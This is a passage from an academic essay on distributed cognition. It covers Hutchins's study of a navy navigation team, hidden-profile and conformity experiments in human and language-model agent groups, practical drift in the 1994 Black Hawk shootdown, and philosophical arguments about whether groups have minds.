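As Hutchins made the links more persuasive, the networks moved faster toward the available interpretations. They "hurry in groups", he wrote, some to one interpretation and some to the other, and then respond only a little to new evidence. He compared the extreme case to a "megamind" imagined by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, and thought it would have a stronger confirmation bias than any individual. He answered only "Perhaps" to the question of whether communication among real people is ever rich enough to produce this. The human evidence he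 cited was a 1982 study in which Robert Buckhout asked groups of witnesses to describe a suspect together. Their descriptions were more complete than those of individuals but also included significantly more wrong details, some of them stereotyped.

The remedy is to let members reach different interpretations before they influence one another. Hutchins found that groups can do this fairly easily as long as communication is not too rich, because members may differ in their internal links, their evidence or their starting point. A group of AI agents copied from one model has fewer sources of difference, mainly what each is told and shown, and random variation in the text each produces. Diversity also has a drawback, because a ship cannot steer by two interpretations and its crew must eventually settle on one.

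Other simulations support part of this. *Collective Cognition*, by Smart, Huynh and colleagues, describes work by Glinton and colleagues (2010) in which a few agents received noisy sensor readings and the rest heard only from their neighbors. An agent changed its belief when its confidence passed a threshold, and then told its neighbors. Chains of belief change were larger when agents gave one another more credibility. This held for every network shape the researchers tried, although the effect was weaker in hierarchies. When many agents were just below the threshold, a single reading could change the beliefs of the whole group, even though nothing about the reading itself was unusual.

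The statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote in a review, *Naval Collective Intelligence* (Shalizi, 1998), that Hutchins's models "really do nothing for the argument". The models do leave out a great deal. According to UC San Diego's course guide *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 5*, the first half of the same chapter argues that people negotiate the meaning of a message using whatever is around them. The simulated members don't negotiate, because activation passes directly from one network to another. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about how often real groups go wrong in this way. They do refute the general claim that more communication must help, since that requires only one counterexample.

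### Hidden profiles

In Hutchins's simulation, the members influence one another too much. A group can also fail because its members don't tell one another what they know. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in a 1985 experiment. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. In one condition, every student read all the information. In the others, the researchers gave each student only part of it, chosen so that the best candidate looked worse to most students than he really was. Each group together still had all the facts.

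Psychologists call such a division a hidden profile. In an invented example, four people are choosing between two job applicants, Ash and Birch, and every strength counts equally.

| Committee member | Ash's strengths in the member's file | Birch's strengths in the member's file |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | experience, languages | writing, punctuality, budgeting |
| Member 2 | experience, teaching | writing, punctuality, budgeting |
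| Member 3 | experience, statistics | writing, punctuality, budgeting |
| Member 4 | experience, negotiation | writing, punctuality, budgeting |
| All four together | 5 strengths | 3 strengths |

Each member sees two strengths for Ash and three for Birch, so all four arrive preferring Birch. If they pooled their files, they would see five strengths for Ash and three for Birch, and would prefer Ash.

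Discussion may not solve the problem, because it favors facts that everyone already has. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact in their file. The chance that at least one of the four mentions Birch's writing is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The chance that anyone mentions Ash's languages is 30%, because only Member 1 knows about them. To prefer Ash, a member has to hear at least two of the three strengths missing from their file, and the chance of that is about 22%, even though nobody is hiding anything or arguing badly.

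Stasser and Titus found the same tendency in their groups. More than four in five groups chose the best candidate when every member had read all the information, but fewer than one in four did when the information was divided among them. Members mostly discussed facts they already had in common and facts that supported their existing preferences, so discussion tended to preserve their mistaken picture of the candidates. The focus on supporting facts further reduces Ash's chances, because a committee member who prefers Birch has little motive to mention Ash's languages.

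The Palau's team avoided this problem by how it divided the work. Each bearing is at first visible to only one sailor, much like Ash's languages. But the team needs three bearings for a fix, and the recorder has a place in the log for each, so a missing one is obvious. The bearing takers also report what they see before anyone asks for an opinion about the ship's position. A hiring committee could copy this by going through every file, strength by strength, before anyone names a favorite. The committee would then be communicating more than before, so Hutchins's conclusion should not be read as advice to talk less. The simulated networks exchange their current confidence in an interpretation, while the committee needs to exchange facts.

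### Hidden profiles in groups of language models

Groups of language models fail in much the same way. In *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025), Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado divided the facts of a decision among several agents and let them discuss it. They also gave all the facts to a single agent running the same model, since a group might fail simply because its model cannot solve the problem.

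The researchers first tested GPT-4.1 and five other models on nine tasks, some adapted from studies of people. None of the groups matched a single agent with complete information, and their accuracy was broadly comparable to that of human groups. The researchers later expanded the test to 65 tasks and 15 models. Groups with divided information were right about 30% of the time, compared with about 81% for single agents with complete information, and larger groups did worse. The agents tended to converge early on the evidence they all shared, without considering what others might know but had not mentioned.

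A difference of about 50 percentage points with the same models is strong evidence that dividing the information caused most of the failures. It doesn't show that every group of agents has this weakness to the same degree. The tasks were built to make the shared facts misleading, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. In ordinary work the shared facts often point the right way, and a group that discusses only those will still get the right answer. (AI teams can also drop a requirement when one agent hands work to another, which is a different kind of loss.)

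### How a majority can hold a group in place

Agents may follow one another even when they have no facts to pool. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of opposed opinions. Most of the pairs were political or social, such as renewable energy versus fossil fuels, but a few were trivial, such as cats versus dogs.

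In the main experiments, each group had 50 agents running the same model. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked it to choose one to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and did not see its own previous opinion. The instructions did not tell it to agree with anyone.

The researchers measured the state of the group by

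m = (number supporting A − number supporting B) / total number,

so m is 0 when the group is evenly split and −1 when everyone supports B. For almost all models and opinions, the probability that an agent would choose A closely followed one formula:

P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures the model's own bias, which is positive if it favors A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbors while an outside field pulls them all in one direction.

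In an invented model with β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 69% of the time. If 95% of the group supports B, m is −0.9 and the chance of choosing A falls to about 6%. As agents keep updating, the group settles with about 94% supporting B and tends to stay there, even though every agent would favor A in an evenly split group. Physicists call such a state metastable, meaning it lasts a long time even though another state fits the system's bias better.

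The group can get stuck in this way only if β is greater than 1 and the bias is weaker than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27. A slightly more biased model, with h = 0.3, would choose A about 77% of the time in an evenly split group, and a group of these agents would return to A even if a large majority favored B. So a modest difference in bias between two models can lead groups of them to opposite results.

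The experiments matched this prediction. With Google's Gemma 3 27B and the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always moved toward the first opinion. When 45 of the 50 agents started with the second, almost every run ended with the second. Groups running the smaller Llama 3.1 8B never got stuck this way on the same pair. When renewable energy was one of the opinions, Gemma groups always returned to it, whatever the starting majority.

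For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. To test the formula, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and ran ten simulations of each pair, starting with 95% of the group holding the opinion the model is biased against. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs where the group kept that majority from those where it returned to the opinion the model favors.

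They also added "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. With the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents moved the 50 ordinary ones to the other opinion, and the group kept it after they were removed. With renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In some cases, fewer than 10% were enough to shift a group for good. Two groups of identical agents, with the same number of stubborn agents present, can therefore hold opposite opinions because of who was there earlier. No agent remembers the earlier influence, which survives only in the list of current opinions.

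De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" in their title to describe a group that holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even start. The term measures departure from the model's own tendency, which may or may not match what people value, so a group stuck on preferring dogs counts as much as one stuck on a harmful policy. The researchers had to impose a starting majority or add stubborn agents to produce these states. The agents saw only the names of the two opinions and the list of supporters. They had no outside evidence, unlike Hutchins's networks or an agent that can read documents or run code. The experiment therefore shows that a majority can override a model's bias when there is little else to consider, but not how often this happens in working systems.

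The effect does not appear to be specific to one setup. The same S-shaped curve appeared with five different wordings of the instructions and with groups of 20 to 500 agents, although the wording sometimes changed which opinion pairs could get stuck. In larger groups, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the models' own bias tended to weaken.

### How group size can change a preference

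In those experiments every agent saw the whole group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that meet only in pairs. They play the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and tries to increase its own score. The agents aren't told how large the group is or asked to reach a general agreement.

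The researchers tested 11 pairs of words with four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. All agents in a group ran the same model. To simulate large groups with less computation, they first recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history of meetings, then drew the agents' choices from these probabilities. Running the models directly gave very similar results.

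They compared an agent's preference before its first meeting with the word that groups of 24 agreed on, over 1,000 runs for each case. Sometimes the group magnified the individual preference. Llama agents leaned toward "Mexican" over "American", and their groups chose "Mexican" even more often. Groups also developed preferences that individual agents lacked. GPT agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" usually agreed on "African". In other cases the group reversed the individual preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay".

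Group size affected how reliably this happened. GPT groups agreed on "African" with the following probabilities:

| Number of agents | Probability of agreeing on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can give either word a lead, which the agents remember and repeat. In a large group, a few early matches involve only a small fraction of the agents, so the general tendency of their responses decides the result. The group size at which one word always won ranged from 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". In a few cases the groups did not agree, most notably large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young" or "less" and "more".

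The group's preference arose from the choices of individual agents combined with the rules for meeting, since the simulations used nothing else. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have 1,365 different histories, counting the empty one. Flint and colleagues measured individual bias from the empty history alone. A model may be neutral before its first meeting and still respond unequally to later ones, for example by switching to "African" after a failed match more readily than to "White". Repeated meetings can turn that small inequality into a general agreement. Testing the same agent over many histories might reveal the inequality, which a test from the empty history alone would miss.

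The model and the group therefore have to be studied together. When choosing between "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same initial preference, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents agreed on "her" while groups of GPT and Llama agents agreed on "his". The rules were the same, so the difference must lie in how the models respond to their histories. Flint and colleagues also distinguish collective bias in this game from misalignment with human values. Both words are equally good solutions, and the researchers make no claim about which one a group ought to choose.

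### Whether a communication pattern can be a reason

Even with the same members, a group can reach a different verdict when the timing, content or scale of their contact changes. The evidence for this is good, because the same models gave different answers when researchers changed only the starting majority, the number of agents or the division of facts. A communication pattern can therefore be an explanatory reason for a decision, and it can meet Davidson's condition that a reason must make a difference to what happens. A motivating reason must also be one that someone acts in light of.

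The members of the hiring committee can sincerely cite writing, punctuality and budgeting as their reasons for choosing Birch, and these are their motivating reasons. Ash lost because Ash's strengths were scattered across four files, but nobody voted for Birch for that reason. A member who had known about the scattering would probably have asked to see the other files.

Conformity is a harder case because an agent can see the majority it follows. "Most of the others support this" could be the agent's own reason for acting, and sometimes a sensible one, since the others may know something it doesn't. We can't tell from the opinion experiments whether the agents had such a reason, because they answered only with the name of an opinion, and the researchers had turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. The majority clearly influenced the choice, but an agent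 might simply be disposed to repeat the most common item on a list, like Quinn's man with the radio.

A person can also act on what she knows about a communication pattern. A manager who knows that early discussion produces quick agreement may schedule a meeting before anyone has read the files, because she wants the matter closed by Friday. The pattern's effect is then part of her motivating reason for calling the meeting, but it is still not part of the committee members' reasons for choosing Birch.

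## How a division of labor changes without a designer

Aboard the Palau, the division of labor once changed in the middle of a job, and Hutchins thought that nobody had chosen the arrangement the team ended up with. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (1991), he used the incident to question the common assumption that the organization of work comes from a plan made by outside designers or by the workers themselves. He told the story again in chapter 8 of *Cognition in the Wild*.

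### The gyrocompass fails

Hutchins was on the bridge of a ship, filming the navigation team, when the main gyrocompass failed as the ship was entering a narrow channel. More than 20 years later, he went back to the recording in *Enaction, imagination, and insight* (Hutchins, 2007) and set out the arithmetic the crew had to do as a result.

In the normal fix cycle, the scale in each alidade follows the gyrocompass, so a bearing taker can read a landmark's true bearing, its direction measured from true north. Without the gyrocompass, he can read only the relative bearing, the angle clockwise from the ship's bow. A landmark directly off the right side has a relative bearing of 090 whichever way the ship is pointing, so the team also needs the ship's heading to draw a line on the chart.

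A magnetic compass gives the heading, but it needs two corrections. Deviation is a small error that arises from the compass's magnetic surroundings on the ship. It changes with the heading, and the crew looks it up on a card near the compass. Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north, which depends on where the ship is. The full sum is

compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing = true bearing.

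Suppose the compass heading is 200 degrees, the deviation on that heading is 2, the local variation is 14, and the bearing taker reports a relative bearing of 120. The true bearing is 200 + 2 + 14 + 120 = 336 degrees. If the total is more than 360, the navigator subtracts 360.

The numbers also come from different places. The compass and the deviation card are near the helm, the relative bearings arrive by phone, and the plotter is at the chart table. Somebody has to bring the numbers together before anyone can add them.

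### Why five additions can replace nine

Each true bearing takes three additions, so a fix on three landmarks takes nine. But only the relative bearing differs from one landmark to the next. The other three numbers add up to the ship's true heading, 200 + 2 + 14 = 216, and the team can work this out once per fix. If the relative bearings are 120, 75 and 310, the rest of the work is

216 + 120 = 336

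216 + 75 = 291

216 + 310 = 526, and 526 − 360 = 166.

The heading takes two additions and each landmark takes one, so three landmarks take five in total. For n landmarks, the number of additions falls from 3n to n + 2.

The shorter method also makes the work easier to share and to schedule. The team can find the heading before the sightings come in, so they need only one addition after hearing a bearing before they can plot it. One person can work out the heading while another adds each bearing to it, and they have to pass only one number between them.

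Using one shared heading for all three bearings has two disadvantages. The heading must be correct at the moment of each sighting, so if the ship swings five degrees between the first sighting and the last, the last bearing will be five degrees out. Also, an arithmetic slip in the heading, such as adding 15 instead of 14, turns all three lines together, as a faulty gyrocompass does, so the triangle they form on the chart may stay small. The same slip in one of nine separate additions would spoil only one line and make the triangle larger.

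### Thirty-eight lines of position

Before the team reached the five-addition method, it went through "a rather chaotic search", as Hutchins describes it, for ways to do the sum and divide the work. The crew tried several versions of the calculation, all of which left out deviation, and plotted 38 lines of position, more than 12 fixes' worth, before anyone noticed the omission.

The error was hard to find partly because it affected all the lines. In the invented example with the church tower, the lighthouse and the water tank, turning all three lines by three degrees puts the ship about 390 meters from its true position. Yet the resulting triangle is smaller than the one produced by a one-degree slip in a single bearing.

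On the Palau, the triangles eventually grew so large that the plotter swore and complained to a colleague that he kept getting "monstrous" ones. He checked the lines for at least one possible source of error and found nothing. Then he laid the hoey on the chart and tried small changes. Turning one landmark's line slightly clockwise made the triangle smaller, and he turned the next line the same way. He said the third bearing aloud, "one two zero", and began to set it on the hoey, but stopped with a sharp breath.

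"I know what he's doing!" he said to himself. He went to the helm, consulted the deviation card and came back saying, "add three to everything". When he redrew the lines with three degrees added to each bearing, the triangle was small.

The plotter's colleague, who timed the bearings, asked whether they were adding three because they were now taking relative bearings. The plotter said no, three was the figure for a southwest heading. The colleague could have added three correctly while misunderstanding why, at least until the ship turned and the figure changed.

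The team then reworked its procedure to include deviation, gradually recovered the ability to plot accurate positions, and settled into a stable arrangement. Hutchins wrote that, in retrospect, this arrangement looked like just the sort of solution one would hope a designer could produce.

### How one adjustment creates the next person's task

Hutchins argued that the new division of labor arose without reflection, through local adaptation, in which each person changed how they did their own part in response to "what appear to them as local task demands". UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a reading guide to the chapter, adds that no representation of the team's overall activity guided the changes.

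Such changes can build on one another, as in this invented example. Suppose the plotter does all the additions himself and falls behind. He asks the recorder for help, and the recorder begins adding the compass heading to each relative bearing before passing it on. The recorder, who used to only write down what he heard, now needs the compass heading, so he gets it from the helm. While he waits for the next sighting, he has the heading and the corrections in front of him, so he adds them together. When the relative bearing arrives, he has one addition left. His subtotal is still on the page when the bearing for the second landmark comes in, and he uses it again.

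The recorder now works out the true heading once per fix. He started doing this because he was waiting with a pencil in his hand, and he didn't need to know that it takes five additions instead of nine. The plotter now receives finished bearings, so he has time to study the triangles and is more likely to notice a term missing from the sum.

Each change makes sense as a response to the situation the previous one created. The recorder's subtotal would have been pointless while the plotter did all the addition. The subtotal also had to be written down to be available for the second bearing. To explain the final arrangement, we need to know the order of the changes and what each person could see, as well as what each was trying to do.

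### Did the organization find the solution first?

Hutchins claimed that the solution was "clearly discovered by the organization itself" before any participant discovered it. This is a stronger claim than that nobody planned the arrangement. It holds only if the pattern appeared in the team's work before any member had it in mind.

The recordings are good evidence that no one planned the new division of labor. Hutchins transcribed the team's speech from audio recordings and filmed their movements, so he could trace changes in who did what. If one member had worked out the arrangement early on, we might expect to hear him give instructions before the others adopted it. The disorder of the search also counts against a plan, since a team with a plan would have had little reason to keep changing its method.

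The second is harder to establish, because people can think without speaking. The discovery of the missing deviation illustrates the problem. According to Hutchins, nothing in the pattern of the team's computations indicated that the discovery was near, and his 1995 analysis failed to explain it. He later proposed that the idea came from the way the plotter handled the hoey. The plotter had just turned two lines clockwise and was still anticipating a small clockwise turn when he looked at the scale for the third, where a clockwise turn means a slightly larger number. Hutchins marked the central steps of this explanation as speculation. Whether or not this explanation is right, a member might just as privately have realized that the heading need only be worked out once, since that is elementary arithmetic.

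Hutchins accepted that some parts of the team's response looked like the products of conscious reflection. When the plotter said to add three to everything, he was clearly reflecting on the procedure, because he was changing the sum for the whole team and knew why. But he was thinking about which numbers to add. Hutchins's claim was mainly about how the team should divide the work, which a member may never consider, even while thinking hard about the calculation.

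Skeptics can object that Hutchins gives too little weight to the members' intentions. *How systemic cognition enables epistemic engineering* (2023) argues that he plays down individuals, their intentions and the way skills arise, because his account of a task assumes that people make the right choices. Everyone on the bridge presumably wanted an accurate fix. When one person hands over an addition to lighten his own load, the person who takes it on means to help. The members were also trained. Hutchins notes that all navigators know about deviation, so "remembered" might describe the plotter's insight as well as "discovered" does. A skeptic could conclude that the organization discovered nothing and that several competent people deliberately solved a series of small problems.

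The skeptic is right that the steps had motivating reasons, and the arrangement could not have come about without them. But those reasons may have concerned only the steps. "I can't keep up" is a reason to ask for help, and "I have a moment" is a reason to do a sum early. Neither is a reason to adopt the whole arrangement, so even if we know every member's reasons, we still need the sequence of steps to explain how the team arrived at it.

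The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Hutchins made. The team probably worked in the new way before any member could have described it. Saying that the organization "discovered" the solution suggests that something recognized it as a solution, but the recordings show no such recognition at the level of the team. A simpler process could have kept the arrangement in place. People keep changing an arrangement when the plotter falls behind or the triangles grow, but they have less reason to change one that works well, so it lasts.

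This is also a single incident on one ship, and Hutchins inferred a great deal from it when he presented it as a close view of the processes that "must be the engines of cultural change". Studies of other workplaces, several of which Naikar and Elix (2016) review in *Integrated System Design*, support the more modest point that groups often reorganize themselves during a job. Researchers found that aircraft carriers had a strict formal hierarchy, but that during complex operations lower-ranking sailors made critical decisions without waiting for approval. No plan set out in advance when this would happen or who would take which role.

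Other cases in the review have something closer to a designer. At a fire, the first captain to arrive takes command, at least temporarily, and assigns roles as more crews come in. Surgical teams settle only the general division of tasks beforehand and assign many of the remaining tasks during the operation. For example, an anesthetist may help the scrub nurse because the circulating nurse is busy. People decided on many of these changes as they made them, even though nobody had designed the arrangements in advance. The lack of an advance plan is therefore weak evidence that nobody thought about the changes.

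### Practical drift over northern Iraq

Local adaptation can also do harm. The fire department in the same review had a rule against approaching a fire from opposite sides, because one crew can push the fire into the other. Yet a firefighter described an emergency in which approaching from opposite sides was the main tactic. Breaking the rule may be the best choice available if both crews know what is happening, but it may kill a crew that is relying on the rule.

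Snook found a slower version of this danger in the 1994 helicopter shootdown. Two fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone under the control of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs others. New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* describes how their pilots mistook the army's Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and fired on them. The fighters' task that day included making sure the airspace was clear. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the order that set out the day's flights had no detailed information about the helicopters, so the AWACS controller did not pass any on, and the pilots did not know a friendly flight was there.

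Snook attributed this to practical drift away from written procedure. An invented example shows how such drift can be dangerous even when every departure is sensible. A written rule requires helicopter crews to file the details of each flight a day ahead. Their passengers often change plans, so the details are usually wrong by morning, and the crews stop filing them and report by radio after takeoff instead. Controllers learn to expect the radio call, but fighter squadrons, which rarely deal with the helicopters, still treat the written schedule as complete. This works for months because the two kinds of aircraft seldom meet. When they finally do, a fighter pilot finds no helicopters on the schedule and takes that as evidence that the ones in front of him are hostile.

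A written procedure guides a crew and lets people who never meet that crew predict what it will do. The helicopter crews can judge whether their shortcut suits their own work, but they cannot easily see who else depends on the rule. Snook's structural explanation is the gap between what each unit does and what the others expect of it. He concluded that the accident happened "because, or perhaps in spite of" everyone behaving as one would expect.

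The Palau's team could adapt more safely because it quickly saw the results of its work. Bad bearings produced large triangles within one fix, and the person drawing the triangles had the skill and motive to find the cause. Units that drift from the rules may get no such signal. Each departure saves effort and nothing goes wrong, so experience seems to confirm that the rule was unnecessary. Researchers studied both cases because of how they turned out, so the cases can't show how often local adaptation ends well. They do suggest that the outcome depends a good deal on whether people find out how their adjustments affect others.

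A critic would still have questions about individuals. The pilots saw the helicopters and fired because they took them for Hinds. This was their motivating reason, and like Othello's it was false. Drift may explain why nothing corrected the mistake, but it leaves open how carefully the pilots looked and whether they should have held their fire while in doubt. The National Interest notes that the wingman, who commanded a fighter squadron, already had a disputed Hind kill from three years earlier. That doesn't show he was too ready to see another, but an investigator would want to ask him about it, and to ask the AWACS crew what they knew about the helicopters that morning.

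The official response did look at individuals. US Deadly Events' *1994 — April 14, Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks* lists a New York Times report of July 1994 headed "Pentagon Finds Human Failure", and another of June 1995 on the acquittal of an Air Force officer. Neither the acquittal nor Snook's account settles whether the officer or anyone else could reasonably have done better. People may behave as most others would in the same position and still neglect a check they could have made.

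### Serving a purpose and being adopted for it

An arrangement serves a purpose if it helps bring about a result that people want. It was adopted for that purpose only if someone set it up, or kept it going, because it would have that result. Working out the heading once per fix helped the Palau's team keep up with the ship, whatever led them to start doing it. If the recorder began only because he had a moment to spare, saving four additions was not his motivating reason, though it may partly explain why the practice lasted.

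The same arrangement can acquire a motivating reason later. Hutchins allowed that the participants may have represented the solution, and so learned it, after it was in place. If one of them then told the next watch to find the heading first because it saves work, that watch would adopt the arrangement for that reason. An observer counting additions would see no difference between the two watches.

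In Iraq, people may have had good reasons for the drifted practices, such as saving time, but nobody adopted them so that a fighter pilot would mistake a friendly helicopter for an enemy. The harms or benefits of a practice don't show why people adopted it, and the same is true of roles that appear among AI agents without anyone assigning them. To show that people adopted an arrangement for its benefit, an investigator has to find someone who knew of the benefit and started or continued the practice because of it. The investigator also has to establish when that person thought of the reason, because one first thought of in the twentieth fix cannot be why the team changed its method in the tenth.

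## Whether the system thinks or only its members do

Hutchins meant it literally when he wrote that the Palau's organization discovered a better way to divide its work. As Blomberg notes, he also credited the navigation team as a whole with perceiving, remembering and detecting errors. Krist Vaesen, in *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, quotes the answer Hutchins gave when colleagues asked whether this was a metaphor: "It's not a metaphorical extension at all." He thought that people had modeled the computer on social systems and then revised their picture of the human being to match the computer, so the vocabulary had fitted groups all along.

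Hutchins's critics can accept everything he observed on the ship's bridge and still deny that the navigation team was thinking. If they are right, a team cannot have a motivating reason of its own.

### What it takes to treat a team as one thinker

Blomberg finds four separate claims in Hutchins's approach:

- Watching people at work gives a better idea of what minds do than laboratory studies alone.
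- A team with its tools is a computational system, and cognitive scientists should study it as a unit.
- A person's thinking can include things outside the body, such as the scale a bearing taker is reading.
- The team itself is a kind of agent, which can remember, perceive and reason.

Someone could accept any of the first three and stop there. But Blomberg argues that it is hard to justify studying the whole team as a unit in cognitive science without also accepting that the team is an agent. To justify it, one would have to show either that the team's computation is itself cognitive or that cognitive scientists need to study it to understand something else that is. The idea that a person's thinking extends into his tools doesn't establish either, because it still concerns one person.

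Hutchins placed the boundary of a cognitive system where the flow of information drops. A bearing taker's eye and the scale in front of it exchange a lot of information, so they belong to the same system. But the bearing taker then phones the bridge with one of 360 possible numbers, which is about 8.5 bits. By Hutchins's own test, the phone line looks like a boundary between two systems.

The philosopher Andy Clark rejects this test. He thinks a narrow channel does not matter if learning and practice have shaped the processes on one side to rely on what comes from the other. The plotter's skills depend on a supply of bearings in this way. Clark also appeals to experience, since a practiced user may feel that she is looking through a tool at the world beyond it. We cannot extend this appeal to a team unless we already assume that the team has experiences.

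Blomberg also tentatively suggests that a team might count as an agent if it computes with representations that are not representations for any of its members. The Palau's team is a poor candidate, because the recorder understands 315 as a bearing and the plotter understands the crossed lines as a position. A better candidate would be an office where a program counts how often clerks reopen each file and delays payment when the count passes a limit. If no clerk ever sees the count, it affects what the office does without representing anything to them. A skeptic could reply that a thermostat also responds to a state nobody is reading, so this condition alone seems too weak.

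### Knowing where the ship is

Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, argued in 2007 that cognition can be distributed even though knowing is not. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is cognitive if it produces results such as knowledge.
2. The navigation team and its instruments produce knowledge of the ship's position.
3. Only people can know or believe anything.

On Giere's view, the team is a cognitive system, but only the plotter and perhaps one or two others know where the ship is. To support restricting knowledge to people, he described someone multiplying ten-digit numbers with a computer. Together they get the answer much faster than she could alone, yet it would be odd to say that the pair had forgotten the answer or regretted forgetting it.

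Vaesen objects that this restriction undoes the distribution. He uses Giere's own example of the Hubble Space Telescope and breaks the production of knowledge into four steps:

capture data → transmit it to Earth → put it in a readable form → turn it into knowledge.

In a proper breakdown of this kind, no part performs the whole task, just as no single part of a watch keeps time. But if only a person can turn data into knowledge, the scientist at the end performs the task that was supposed to belong to the whole system. It then seems more natural to speak of two systems, a telescope that produces data and a scientist who produces knowledge from it, which is the traditional picture Giere wanted to replace.

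In *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, Giere replied that he had never treated people and instruments as equals, and that scientific cognition centers on people without being confined to them. He could have added that a scientist with no images learns nothing about a galaxy by giving her approval, so approving the result is only part of producing the knowledge. Vaesen answers that depending on a telescope does not make the scientist and the telescope one system. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about where one system ends and another begins, and further observation on the bridge would not settle it. Whichever of them is right about the boundary, Giere's restriction rules out a motivating reason that belongs to the team.

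### Several agents without an additional one

People say that the team fixed the ship's position, and no single member did. Kirk Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, denies that this requires a further agent called the team. The sentence can mean either of two things:

- There was a fix, and each member of the team helped to bring it about.
- There was a fix, and an additional agent, the team, brought it about.

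The first meaning is enough to make the sentence true. If four people carry a piano upstairs, there are only four carriers, even if the piano is too heavy for any one of them. Ludwig says the same of problem solving, where the number of agents doesn't depend on whether a member could have done the task alone.

Clark and David Chalmers had proposed that a process outside the head should count as cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head. Ludwig criticizes the extension of this principle to groups, under which a group remembers if it does what we would call remembering in a person's head. He holds that arguments from the extended principle are either invalid or assume what they set out to prove.

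The best reply is Theiner, Allen and Goldstone's *Recognizing group cognition* (2010), which focuses on particular capacities, such as memory and problem solving, rather than the general question of what makes a process cognitive. Drawing on studies of groups, they argue that some capacities we ordinarily ascribe to individuals can also be aptly ascribed to groups. This is a better starting point than grammar, because researchers can measure how well a group recalls a list or solves a problem and test what changes its performance.

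Ludwig can accept all such measurements and say they describe several people acting together under various arrangements. He seems right that success at a task is not by itself evidence of a group mind. But his argument does not show that there are no group minds, since they could exist even if success at a task is not evidence for them.

### Whether a group's beliefs would do any work

Robert Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, asks what a group's mental states would explain. His example is Microsoft's intention to develop a new operating system. Suppose the company hires someone called Sally. The members of a committee voted for her, an employee sent the offer, and others arranged her office key and her pay. Once we know what these people thought and did, an additional intention belonging to Microsoft explains nothing further. Rupert's conclusion follows from two premises:

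1. If nobody can show that group cognitive states have distinctive effects, and there is no independent reason to believe in them, we should tentatively conclude that there are none.
2. At present nobody can show this, and there is no such reason.

The same reasoning applies to the Palau. The plotter sees where the lines cross, and the conning officer looks at the plot and orders a turn. A further belief held by the team would have nothing left to cause. The argument resembles Davidson's requirement that a reason cause the action, applied to a group's states.

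Robert Goldstone and Todd Gureckis objected that the argument would also rule out individual minds, since brain cells might explain everything a person does. Rupert answers that each of us has first-person evidence of having mental states, even if we are often wrong about our particular motives. He also distinguishes replacing psychology with neuroscience from removing a redundant item within psychology. Psychological explanations capture patterns that have no natural description in terms of cells, but a committee's supposed intention competes with its members' intentions, which are already psychological.

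Bryce Huebner raised a subtler version of the objection in 2008. He argued that even a single person's component parts carry the same content as the person's own thoughts, so Rupert would have to discard the person's thoughts as duplicates. Rupert accepts something close to this, since he thinks a person's cognition is the activity of those parts, with no separate personal level above them. Readers who find that unbelievable have a reason to doubt his argument about groups as well.

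Sprevak and Statham (2015) offer what may be the strongest reply in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, because they question whether explanations without group states are simpler. If Microsoft has beliefs and intentions, the theory needs no new kind of state, since psychologists already recognize these kinds in people. They argue that counting individual states does not favor Rupert either. They grant that such counts can matter in physics, where Wolfgang Pauli reasonably explained the energy missing from a form of radioactive decay by proposing one unseen particle per decay and not a million. But a group's belief would be made up of what its members think and do, so it would not be an additional ingredient as a second particle would.

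This reply weakens the appeal to simplicity but provides no evidence for group minds. Sprevak and Statham assume, for the sake of argument, that a company is enough like a person to have beliefs. Rupert challenges that assumption in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (2019). The name "jade" covers two different minerals, and "belief" might likewise name one kind of state in a person and another in a court. On a widely held theory, a state is a belief because of its place in a large network of other states, including hope, fear, memory and perception. It is doubtful that a court has a network of the same shape. Rupert makes the same objection to Christian List and Philip Pettit's account of group agents, which he considers too schematic to show that groups and people have the same kind of state.

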